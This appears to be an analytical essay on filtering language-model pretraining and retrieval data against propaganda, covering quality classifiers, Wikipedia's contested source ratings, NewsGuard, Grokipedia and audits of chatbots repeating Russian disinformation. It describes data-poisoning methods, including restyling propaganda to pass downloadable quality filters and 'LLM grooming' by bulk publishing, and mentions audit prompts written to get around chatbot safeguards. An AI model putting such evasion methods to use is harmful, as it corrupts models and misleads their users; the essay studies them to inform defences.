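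Several of their other results weigh against relying on judgments about sources. In a test on a smaller model, choosing pages by PageRank, which measures how well linked a page is, gave a lower score than not choosing at all (26.1 against 27.5). Adding hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to their best web selection lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9. People's opinions of quality were also of little use for picking good training text.

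This is strong evidence for scoring the text and ignoring the publisher if a developer only wants a model that does well on tests, but it is much weaker evidence when the concern is deception. PageRank measures popularity, so its failure doesn't show that reliability labels would fail. Higher test scores also don't show that a filter stops fabrications.

Since 2024 developers have mostly extended these recipes. *EngGPT2*, a model released in March 2026, was still trained on FineWeb-Edu. Nvidia combined three classifiers to sort the pages in its Nemotron-CC corpus into five tiers. The German filters in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) score each page separately for coherence, information value and educational quality. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores pages on writing, coherence, completeness and safety and removes any that fail on even one, which cut one corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2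 billion.

Researchers have also extended quality classifiers beyond English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes one project with a separate classifier for each of 20 languages and another that used machine translation to cover 17. This work is needed because English classifiers give odd scores to text in other languages. Ostendorff found that the DataComp-LM classifier gave the typical non-English site a score of 0.29 and the typical English site 0.0005, while one of the Nemotron-CC classifiers scored English sites higher.

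These newer systems measure more aspects of a text than the LLaMA filter did, but they still use only the text. Ostendorff's survey of current practice found that the only outside signals production filters used were domain blocklists and lists of pages shared on social media.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much a change of style alone would raise a page's score. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a large language model rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nemotron-CC.

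| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Newly admitted at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column shows the share of rewritten pages that passed although their originals had scored 2 or lower. These figures come from the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives a different figure for FineWeb-Edu, about 7%.

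One of the pages was a review by someone who put chocolate chips in a cup of tea and enjoyed it. The original scored 0.52, and the rewritten version, which has a heading and refers to "the user", scored 2.76. Penedo and colleagues round scores to whole numbers, so the rewritten review would count as a 3 and enter the corpus. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked with the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

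Part of the problem seems to come from the large model that the small one imitates. When three students rated each of 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked those pages from the ones whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

A defender of text scoring could argue that tidy pages partly deserve their higher scores, because they may be better training material than messy pages with the same facts. Some developers already paraphrase web pages in Wikipedia's style to improve them. This is a fair defense of using the classifier to pick useful text, but not of using it to prevent poisoning, because a propagandist can tidy a page as easily as anyone else.

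The experiment shows that changing a page's style can get it past a quality filter, but not that propaganda has entered a real model this way. The pages were ordinary, nobody trained a model on the newly admitted text, and the automatic rewriting probably introduced some errors. Most of the rewritten pages also still failed. However, this was a crude attempt with one set of instructions. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is free to download, so a determined attacker could score many drafts and publish only those that pass.

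Attackers may not need a disguise either. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on other people's websites. They found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the *Olmo 3* filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments.

### What a publisher label adds

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a score based on an article's text reflects its publisher's record. They ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking site rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets it rated low. They found no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.085). Because the samples were so large, this result implies that the shares of articles passing the filter would have differed by only about 2 percentage points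 between the groups, whatever cut-off a developer chose.

The ratings were for outlets, and unreliable outlets print plenty of true stories, so the test doesn't show how the filter treats false articles in particular. It does show that the filter missed the information that a publisher label carries. The filter copied a 2020 design, and newer classifiers might do somewhat better if careless outlets also tend to write badly, but they could still miss a well-funded propaganda site that writes well.

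A text score also can't distinguish between identical texts. If Agence France-Presse and a month-old website publish the same paragraph about the minister's bribe, both copies get the same score. A reader who knew the publishers would trust the agency's copy far more because of its record, which isn't part of the text.

Labels would still leave most pages to the classifier, even if researchers could extend them to unrated sites by predicting permanence, meaning how long citations to a site survive on Wikipedia. But a developer can store a page's label next to its score and use both. The label adds nothing when a page from a rejected publisher scores low, because the text filter already removes that page. It matters most when a page scores 4 out of 5 but comes from a publisher with a record of fabrication, since the filter would keep that page and might even repeat it in the training data.

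## The case against relying on Wikipedia's editors

A label helps in such a case only if editors rated the publisher on its record and not on its politics. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001 and left the following year, thinks politics decided many of the ratings, and Republicans in the US Congress have taken up the complaint. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organisation, separately accuses a group of editors of slanting articles about Israel. A developer who adopted biased ratings could spread the bias further than Wikipedia does, because chatbot users would see neither the label nor the argument behind it.

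### Sanger's objection to the list

Sanger calls the perennial sources list ideologically one-sided in *Abolish source blacklists*, one of nine proposals for reforming Wikipedia that he published in 2025. Editors have deprecated Breitbart, the Daily Caller and the Epoch Times, and they rate the New York Post, The Federalist and much of Fox News's reporting generally unreliable. They rate The New York Times, CNN, MSNBC and the left-wing magazines The Nation and Mother Jones generally reliable.

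Sanger gives two accounts of the history behind the list. In the one he attributes to editors, right-wing talk radio and websites spread so much misinformation that Wikipedia had to become stricter, especially after 2016. In his own, the American press was already one-sided before Fox News appeared, most of it stopped trying to be neutral after 2016, and Wikipedia then adopted the established press's opinion of its new competitors. Editors do consider how other reputable publications treat a source, so a prejudice those publications share can end up in the ratings.

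The dispute is partly about what neutrality means. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger wants articles to take no side on divisive subjects, even where one side dominates universities or the mainstream media. Wikipedia's policy is to represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so whoever rates the sources has a large say in which views an article includes. This is why Sanger cares so much about the list of source ratings, which editors describe as only a summary of past discussions.

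He cites stories that he says low-rated outlets reported long before mainstream ones accepted them, including the Hunter Biden laptop story and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He also says that most conservatives who worked on political articles have left in disgust. If so, fewer people remain to object when editors discuss a conservative outlet.

The examples don't show that the ratings are wrong, because we can't judge a publisher by its vindicated stories without also counting its false ones. The lopsided list doesn't show it either, since it would look the same whether editors judged conservative outlets more harshly or the conservative outlets that people tried to cite published more falsehoods. Editors have also deprecated left-wing outlets, including Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone.

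Editors don't always treat sources the way the list rates them. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, trained a program to predict a source's label from how editors add, keep and remove links to it. In history articles, the program gave the Jewish Virtual Library an 81% chance of being reliable, although editors reject it on the list and Sanger names it as a religious source that Wikipedia shuts out. In COVID-19 articles, it gave the left-leaning Huffington Post a 7% chance, although that outlet is listed as fairly reliable on non-political subjects. These are only two cases, but a developer who used the list alone would miss both discrepancies.

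Sanger would drop the list, let editors cite far more sources, and have them attribute controversial claims to whoever made them. He would also tell readers how different groups assess each source. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses* makes a related proposal to allow competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared viewpoint. The list could then remain as the guide for one viewpoint, which Sanger calls "GASP" (globalist, academic, secular and progressive).

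A chatbot that looks things up could follow part of this advice by writing "Breitbart reports that" before a claim. Attribution is harder in training, because the model may learn the claim without learning who made it. Telling users how different groups assess a source also requires someone to record those assessments, so in practice a developer would need one list per group instead of no lists. And Sanger's essay has no rule for sites recently created to deceive, which matter most to a developer worried about poisoning.

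### Why editors banned Sanger

In June 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger indefinitely. He had proposed a WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group of volunteers who would bring more viewpoints to the site. While editors were debating whether to recognise it, he posted a link to the debate for his 91,000 followers on X, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Wikipedia's rules forbid canvassing, which means selectively inviting people who are likely to take one's side.

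The editor who closed the discussion found a "clear consensus" for the ban and wrote that participants generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed off the site and was not there to build an encyclopedia. Many also worried that he was calling for people to expose editors' real identities. Sanger has long wanted administrators to identify themselves. Dariusz Jemielniak, a researcher quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Wikipedia Founder Is Barred From Editing Articles on the Site* (2026), describes him as "very against anonymity".

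Defenders of the ban say Sanger's opinions had nothing to do with it. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, an editor of 25 years writes that Sanger's offence was recruiting a sympathetic crowd where other editors couldn't oversee who was invited, not proposing the project. An administrator told 404 Media they had warned Sanger about similar behavior two months earlier. DT Next's *Editing ban* quotes a Wikimedia Foundation press officer who also gave canvassing as the reason.

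In the Washington Examiner's *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (2026), Sanger says a mob threw him out. He argues that the charge of being "not here to build the encyclopedia" is too vague to disprove, and that his real offence was failing to share the site's outlook. He suspects that some administrators secretly take money, but concedes that their anonymity makes this hard to prove. He also complained to 404 Media that nobody had brought formal charges or separated the prosecutor from the judge. The process was untidy, since such discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but somebody banned him early, and he was briefly reinstated before the final ban.

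Both readings fit the known facts fairly well. He did what the rule forbids, and the people who enforced it mostly disliked his project. The ban matters to developers because editors use the same kind of open discussion to rate publishers. Without a rule against canvassing, the owner of a propaganda site could send thousands of followers to argue for a better label. But the rule also makes it harder to change who takes part, so if the regulars lean one way, it helps preserve that bias.

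### The dispute with the Anti-Defamation League

In June 2024, editors rated the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including antisemitism where it overlaps with the conflict. They said the ADL acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group and had published misleading claims without retracting them. They still rated it generally reliable on other subjects, such as American hate groups. Sanger puts much of the ADL's material among the religious sources that editors have "deprecated or blacklisted", but "generally unreliable" is a milder rating and applies to the ADL only on some subjects.

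The ADL published its criticism of Wikipedia nine months later, in March 2025. Its report, *Editing for Hate*, accuses about 30 editors of coordinating to slant articles on Israel, and the ADL asks AI developers to rely less on Wikipedia.

The earlier rating gives the ADL a motive to attack Wikipedia, but that doesn't make its report wrong, nor does the report make the rating wrong. The report would bear on the rating if the accused editors had swung the 2024 discussion, which anyone can check because the comments are public and signed. A researcher could leave out the accused accounts' arguments and ask whether a fair closer would still have reached the same finding.

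The ADL's request mostly concerns Wikipedia's articles, which a developer can treat separately from its source ratings. A developer persuaded by the accusation could give Wikipedia's pages on the conflict less weight and ignore editors' ratings for that subject, but still use their ratings of health sites, for example. That would be a reasonable precaution because the editors are themselves a party to the dispute.

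### Letters and inquiries from Congress

Soon after the ADL's report appeared, 23 House members from both parties repeated its main accusations in a letter to the Foundation (Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz, 2025). They noted that search engines and language models draw on Wikipedia, and asked whether the Foundation had investigated covert work by foreign governments and when it verified editors' identities. The Foundation's general counsel replied in May.

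The House Oversight Committee (2025) went further in August, when its chairman, James Comer, and a subcommittee chairwoman, Nancy Mace, both Republicans, asked the Foundation for records since January 2023. They wanted evidence of coordinated editing by governments and universities, the Foundation's own analyses of bias, and the Arbitration Committee's records of misconduct. They also asked for names, IP addresses and other identifying details of editors the Arbitration Committee had acted against.

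Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that the US Constitution gives Congress no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Bandler reported for JNS, a Jewish news agency, that the ADL welcomed the House Republicans' inquiry into Wikipedia. Sanger also welcomed it in *On the cybersecurity subcommittee’s Wikipedia investigation*.

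The deadline was 10 September. In late October, according to JNS's *Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials*, the Foundation said it had responded and was in regular contact with the committee's staff. Mace's office said the Foundation still hadn't produced all the documents.

The source list became an issue in October 2025, when Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation. In the letter, reproduced in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, he contrasted pairs of ratings. Editors consider CNN and MSNBC generally reliable but Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science. They give their top rating to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-leaning group that tracks extremists, but have deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation,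 a conservative think tank.

The Heritage example is weaker than it looks, because editors had a non-political reason to treat the organisation as a threat. The Techdirt article on Sanger's ban mentions a leaked Heritage plan to expose anonymous editors, which Cruz left out. The plan might justify blocking Heritage's links, but it has no bearing on whether Heritage's research is accurate.

Cruz also cited research by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia articles attach more negative sentiment to right-leaning terms than to left-leaning ones. That research measured how articles are worded, which does not by itself show that the source ratings are biased.

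He then argued that the problem extends to AI, because every major language model has trained on Wikipedia. After Sanger's ban, Berrien made a similar claim in the conservative Daily Wire article *Wikipedia Silences Own Founder’s Attempt To Moderate*. Neither shows how much training on Wikipedia changes a model's politics, and most of a model's training text comes from elsewhere.

Senator Ted Cruz asked for records of how Wikipedia handles bias (Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cruz Says Wikipedia Has ‘Left-Wing Bias’*) and how it categorises sources on its list of source ratings (Washington Examiner's *Cruz presses Wikipedia to address concerns ‘systemic bias’ is promoting left-wing ideology*). A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation called much of Cruz's letter "misunderstandings" (Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*). Legis1 reports that the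 Foundation hired the law firm Holland & Knight as a federal lobbyist in the second quarter of 2026.

In a letter released in May 2026, Representatives Michael Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, objected to AI companies' use of Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube and Yelp in answers about elections, arguing that well-funded campaigns can flood such sites (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). They asked the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X how each company judged the reliability and partisan balance of its sources.

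They also asked the companies to promise not to lower the ranking of official campaign websites. That would protect these sites from any source rating, even though candidates have an obvious reason to mislead voters about themselves and their opponents. In a follow-up letter in July, also from the Office of Rep. Lawler, the two men told four federal agencies that the companies had replied and acknowledged the limits of voluntary safeguards. They urged the agencies to coordinate a public response.

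### Whether other raters agree

One way to test the charge of bias is to compare the editors' ratings with those of people who didn't take part in Wikipedia's discussions. If the editors alone distrusted a group of outlets, they would need to explain why.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that the sets generally correlated strongly. They combined the ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 sites. Fact-checkers and media researchers therefore mostly agree about which news sites are better, even though their methods differ.

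Wikipedia's editors may not agree with outside raters. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared the editors' list with Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website that rates the bias and accuracy of media outlets. The website covered only 272 of the list's 1,156 domains, and the two sets of ratings for those domains were "weakly aligned". The researchers also retrained their program to predict the website's ratings instead of Wikipedia's. Its average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61, compared with about 0.8 for Wikipedia's ratings. When the retrained program called a source unreliable, Media Bias/Fact Check agreed only 32% of the time.

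Part of the gap arises because nearly half of the domains on the list were blacklisted, often for spam, and a site that rates news outlets has no reason to cover most of those. D'Ignazi and colleagues also point out that Wikipedia's editors rate Media Bias/Fact Check itself generally unreliable, so an editor wouldn't be embarrassed by the mismatch. Still, the comparison gives developers no reason to assume that Wikipedia's labels are interchangeable with a commercial or academic index.

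Sanger might reply that experts and editors are the same sort of people. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked nearly 2,000 ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 websites, divided equally among mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news sites. Democrats and Republicans differed, but both trusted the mainstream sites more than the other two kinds. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

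That substantially answers the claim that only the left distrusts such sites. It answers Cruz less completely, because telling a major newspaper from a fake news site is much easier than deciding whether CNN deserves a better label than Fox News. People also tend to distrust outlets they have never heard of, so a careful but obscure publisher would do badly in the crowd's ratings.

Language models can also rate sources, and much more cheaply. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings correlated closely with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.79) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50). By default the ratings favored liberal outlets, and when the researchers told the models to adopt a party's identity, the ratings shifted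 strongly towards that party's outlets. Newer models may rate sources better, but they were probably trained on Wikipedia, so a developer couldn't count on one as an independent check of Wikipedia's labels.

Agreement among raters can't settle the question, however strong it is. Suppose rater $i$ gives an outlet the score

$$r_i = q + b + e_i$$

Here $q$ is the outlet's true reliability, $b$ is a bias that all the raters share, and $e_i$ is the rater's own error. If these three are unrelated to one another and the raters make errors of similar size, the correlation between two raters is

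$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

A bias that raters share raises their agreement exactly as true reliability does. If reliability accounts for 90% of the variation in scores and individual error for 10%, two raters' scores correlate at 0.9. That correlation stays the same if reliability accounts for only 60%, shared bias for 30% and error for 10%, but the correlation between a rater's scores and the truth falls from about 0.95 to about 0.77. Nobody could detect this fall by comparing raters.

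Researchers need raters with different biases to separate the two, which is why the Republicans in Pennycook and Rand's sample are so useful. Blind fact-checking of individual claims would be better still. Likewise, a rater who disagrees with the others isn't necessarily the biased one, so the loose match with Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't show that Wikipedia's editors are biased.

### Buying ratings from professionals

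A developer who doesn't trust volunteers can pay for ratings. NewsGuard, a New York company founded in 2018, employs journalists to score news sites out of 100 points on nine criteria. A site earns 22 points, the most for any criterion, if it doesn't repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content, and 18 if it gathers and presents information responsibly. The other criteria include correcting errors, separating news from opinion, avoiding deceptive headlines and disclosing who owns the site. NewsGuard asks a publisher for comment before it deducts points.

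A uniform checklist has advantages over a public argument because every site faces the same questions and a developer can see which ones it failed. However, each criterion is pass or fail, so a site that failed only the first would still score 78, which NewsGuard classes as generally credible. A developer trying to keep out fabrications should check the result for the first criterion as well as the total.

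Microsoft has licensed NewsGuard's ratings, including for its Bing chatbot. NewsGuard also sells AI companies data on false claims and publishes audits of their chatbots, so it judges the products of potential customers. Wikipedia's editors have no such commercial interest. Their list is also free, while NewsGuard charges for most of its data.

Paid professionals have also been accused of political bias. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft about their dealings with NewsGuard, which he accused of helping to censor Americans. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard. When two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merged that year, the FTC barred them from steering advertising away from publishers because of their politics. NewsGuard sued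 the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions in violation of the First Amendment.

This dispute shows that the government can pressure NewsGuard more directly than it can pressure Wikipedia's editors. A regulator can act on NewsGuard through its office, paying customers and legal budget. When members of Congress objected to Wikipedia's list, they had to write to the Wikimedia Foundation, which doesn't control the list.

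### Grokipedia as a replacement

Elon Musk, who shares Sanger's view of Wikipedia, tried to replace it. His company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok language model, on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Grokipedia has no list of approved publishers, so it gives some idea of what happens when an encyclopedia drops Wikipedia's rules on sources.

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within days and compared it with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. More than half of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations in total, and it cited different kinds of sources.

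| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more on Lin and colleagues' scale of 0 to 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows are a circular test of quality. Wikipedia's editors wrote the labels and then spent years removing the sources they had rejected, so Wikipedia was bound to score better than Grokipedia. Musk built Grokipedia because he disagreed with judgments like theirs, and he could take a low score as proof that it worked.

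The last row helps because Lin and colleagues' scores come from outside Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that sites scoring 0.2 or less made up only 0.03% of citations on Grokipedia, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. If the outside experts share a bias with Wikipedia's editors, as Sanger would expect, this test has the same bias. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations on either site. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though the study was independent of it.

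Some of the findings about Grokipedia don't depend on anyone's source ratings. It cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times. It also linked to more than 1,000 conversations between Grok and users of X. In one, a user asked Grok for "some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from Grok's answer went into the article about him. Anyone who can get a chatbot to make an accusation could plant it in an encyclopedia this way, and other models could then pick it up.

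Without Wikipedia's sourcing rules, Grokipedia cited Breitbart 566 times and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times 2,903 times. Wikipedia hardly ever cited either. A developer who dropped the labels to be fairer to American conservatives would also let in foreign state media. In Grokipedia's favor, 19 of its 100 most-cited sources were academic, compared with 2 of Wikipedia's, so it relied less on the news outlets that Sanger distrusts.

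Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok is supposed to review. DiResta and Robertson (2026) noticed that suggestions were no longer getting decisions, as they report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. To test whether Grok was only avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had gone public. That suggestion got no decision either.

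They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found that the system had stopped deciding on them around 24 April 2026, leaving 13,002 unresolved. Before then, it had accepted about three-quarters of factual corrections. The text seems to have stopped changing too, since none of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after that date had changed. As of August, xAI had made no announcement, and DiResta and Robertson didn't know whether it was preparing a new version or had abandoned the project.

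The record of past decisions was unreliable as well. After what looks like a mass rewrite in March, Grokipedia's log listed many accepted suggestions as rejected, even when the changes were still in the articles. Meanwhile, AI systems continued to use the site. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis from March that found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI answers from chatbots and search engines, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia.

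## Do planted sources change what models say?

Citation counts like Grokipedia's show that AI systems use a site, but not that the site changes their answers. If planted pages rarely change answers, a developer who filters them out gains little and also loses any true material the filter removes. Most research on this question concerns one group of Russian websites, and two teams that tested it in early 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions.

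### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. It began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites only republish content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, so one false claim can seem to come from many places.

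The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or 3.6 million a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the network's English sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the website of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers each.

The nonprofit inferred that the articles were probably meant for machines. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it. NewsGuard reports that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives "can actually change worldwide AI".

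This is decent evidence that some propagandists want to influence AI, but it doesn't show that they succeed. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. An automated site may also have few readers simply because it is bad.

### Grooming and data voids

The rival explanation is that chatbots repeat propaganda because of data voids. If a chatbot searches for a claim that no serious newspaper has covered, it may find only the sites that invented or repeated the claim. It would then repeat the propaganda even if nobody had tried to influence chatbots.

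A simple ratio shows how the two explanations are related. Suppose $x$ planted pages and $y$ credible pages discuss a claim. The planted share is

$$s = \frac{x}{x + y}$$

If a subject has 250 planted pages and 100,000 credible ones, the planted share is about 0.25%. With only 10 credible pages, it is 96%. Search engines and training don't depend on this share alone, but it is a useful way to think about the dispute. Someone who grooms a model raises the number of planted pages, $x$, while a data void is a subject where the number of credible pages, $y$, is small.

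Both can happen at once, as NewsGuard's own staff say. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote its audit, later argued that propaganda exploits gaps in online information (Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*). NewsGuard's co-chief executive blames the gaps even more directly in the title of his commentary (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*). A filter lowers $x$ but can't raise $y$. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often the problem arises and what would fix it.

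### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each story in three ways, for 450 answers in total. The "innocent" version was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" version assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" version was designed to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

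Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, a few weeks after NewsGuard published. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and just four of those used the link to support the false claim.

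The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked broadly, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They didn't.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims taken from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

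The pattern fits the data void explanation, but the evidence is limited. The 416 answers came from only 13 different questions, and all 34 links came from answers to five of them. Copilot produced 28 of the links and Grok-2 the other six, so the result may reflect Copilot's search engine as much as the web. The pattern also doesn't rule out grooming. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. But a network that copies everything will fill many voids without aiming at them.

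Gemini's results are the hardest to reconcile with either explanation. It gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, yet it never linked to Pravda. It might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up, and the study's results don't show which.

### Why the rates differ so much

NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. The two results measure different things, but NewsGuard's question assumed the ban had happened, so it invited an explanation where a yes-or-no question would have invited a check.

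NewsGuard's figure is also an average over its three styles of question. For example, if the malign prompts had produced false answers 80% of the time, the other two styles would have needed to do so only about 10% of the time to give the same average. An ordinary user therefore can't infer from the headline number how often to expect a false answer.

The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. That seems a little unfair, because NewsGuard's rules classed an answer that called the claim misinformation as a debunk. Their complaint that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts is stronger, because nobody else can rerun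 the audit exactly. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest. Its chief operating officer has promoted two of its datasets as guardrails that "completely eliminated" such false claims in its own experiment.

Neither team sampled the questions people actually ask. NewsGuard's rate is closer to measuring how easily someone can get a chatbot to repeat a planted story, while the other study's rate is closer to what a curious person would see after asking a plain question.

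Neither audit shows that the Pravda pages caused the false answers. Only 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers linked to a Pravda story, while about 151 repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. Because Pravda copies its material, a chatbot could also have found the same story on RT.

Some of the coverage made the finding sound more alarming. NewsGuard first said that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza (2025) said in its headline that the network had flooded their training data. NewsGuard contributed to the confusion by describing grooming, later in the same report, as the saturation of training data. Its audit examined only the chatbots' answers and didn't separate the effects of retrieval from those of training.

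### Later audits

Nobody seems to have repeated either audit exactly, but several groups have since run similar ones. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, published 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) reports that 18% of the answers cited a source tied to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view, so wording mattered here as well. Only two links led to the Pravda network, and most of the Russian material came from other state-linked sources, such as RT and Sputnik.

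In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions, half neutral and half leading, about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, though the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. The three-quarters figure looks like a big improvement on the 48% of 2025, but the new test left out malign prompts, so some of the gain may come from easier questions.

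Demos, a British think tank, studied a different operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it, and the EU has sanctioned it. Of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6% served the operation's purpose and 30.9% used its claims without warning about the source (Miller, in *AI Manipulation*). About 52% openly rebutted the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The models linked to the foundation's material through 437 addresses, so blocking its own website would have removed only part of it. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that Demos had used a retired model, available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

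The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates the disinformation risk of news sites. It deliberately built its questions from data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media falsely reported as captured. GDI asked Mistral Large about it eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's Defense Ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

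| Audit | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Neutral, leading and malign questions about Pravda stories | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 33.55% |
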